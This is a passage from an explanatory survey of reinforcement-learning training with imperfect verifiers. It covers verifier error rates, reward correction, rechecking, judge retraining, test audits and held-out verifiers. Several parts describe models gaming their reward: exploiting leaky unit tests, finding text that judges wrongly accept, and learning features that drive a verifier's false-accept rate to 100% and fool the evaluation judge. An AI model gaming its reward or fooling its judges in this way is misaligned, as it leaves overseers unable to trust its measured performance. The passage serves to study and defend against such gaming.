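The share of accepted programs that failed the additional tests didn't grow during training, and only about half of those programs were actually wrong. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests let through existing kinds of errors but didn't cause new ones. A gap in one task's tests also gives the model little it can reuse on other tasks, unlike a word that makes a judge accept anything.

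Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, but for one of them the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might behave differently.

### Why some studies call imperfect verifiers good enough

Gupta and Joshi's survey explains much of the apparent conflict by distinguishing the kinds of error the studies introduced. Those with optimistic results mostly reversed rewards at random. One with pessimistic results replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

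The effect of random errors also depends on whether they reverse individual rewards or the rewards of whole groups. In a programming study cited in the survey, the best result stayed within two points of error-free training when whole groups were reversed up to 15% of the time, but reversing 10% of individual rewards reduced accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected individual reversals to have little lasting effect.

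Training settings can also turn a delay into a permanent loss. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. Under such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' model settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller t−f leaves more violations however long training continues.

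An imperfect verifier can therefore improve a capable model when the verifier's errors are nearly random. This doesn't justify using a judge with exploitable errors, even if its measured f is low.

### Which remedies work against which errors?

If the error rates are known and random, a developer can replace the reward b with

(b−f)/(t−f).

If the verifier accepts valid outputs at rate t and violations at rate f, the corrected reward averages (t−f)/(t−f) = 1 for valid outputs and (f−f)/(t−f) = 0 for violations, so it equals the true reward on average. When t−f is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very noisy. The correction also can't identify which accepted outputs are violations, so if the verifier accepts every violation with some feature, those violations receive the same corrected reward as accepted valid outputs.

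The table compares remedies by the errors researchers tested them on. The first three rows come from Gupta and Joshi, the fourth from Egashira and colleagues, and the last from Zhang.

| Remedy | Errors tested | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for estimated error rates | False rejections tied to a format | Score rose from 20.4 to 31.2 | A similar correction failed on wrong references based on the model's own errors |
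| Having a small model recheck rejected answers | False rejections by rules | 2.6 to 2.8 points gained | Rechecking rejections can't remove false accepts |
| Retraining a judge on its discovered errors | Exploitable false accepts | Average false accepts per run fell from 655 to 42, with no collapses | A new search found text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time |
| Alternating with a perfect verifier | Planted false accepts | Use every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays; preventing collapse took use every 2 steps | The model usually kept producing the feature |
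| Auditing tests before training | Leaky unit tests | The 18 worst of 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false accepts | The audit finds only errors that its samples reveal |

A stronger verifier may also help less than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed outputs but improved training by only 0.8 points.

Alternating between a perfect and an imperfect verifier during training can still make the imperfect one useless as a filter. In most of these experiments, f for the imperfect verifier rose to 100% because the model learned to combine the feature with correct reasoning. The perfect verifier kept the model accurate, but the imperfect one could no longer catch the model's remaining mistakes.

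Zhang's audit needs only 16 samples per task from the untrained model. The developer runs these programs on both the original and the additional tests and looks for any that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs accepted during training failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

No remedy has been shown to handle random errors, consistent errors and exploitable false accepts together. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

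### Checking with a verifier that played no part in training

Suppose training raises a model's acceptance rate to 95%, and the verifier accepts every valid output. It may be that 95% of the outputs now meet the requirement and f, the share of invalid outputs the verifier accepts, is zero. The acceptance rate would also be 95% if only 10% of the outputs met the requirement and f had risen to 94%, and 89% of the accepted outputs would then be violations. Filtering the outputs with the same verifier would not distinguish these two cases.

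A developer can detect the difference by regularly scoring training outputs with a held-out verifier that never supplies a reward. If the training reward rises while the held-out score stalls or falls, the developer can stop training and label a sample of the outputs on which the verifiers disagree. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score beside the training reward, and measuring t and f on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

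A held-out judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. The survey describes models that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. A developer who repeatedly picks the training run with the best held-out score also starts to select for the held-out judge's errors. People therefore need to label a random sample of the outputs the final system delivers, including some that both judges accepted.
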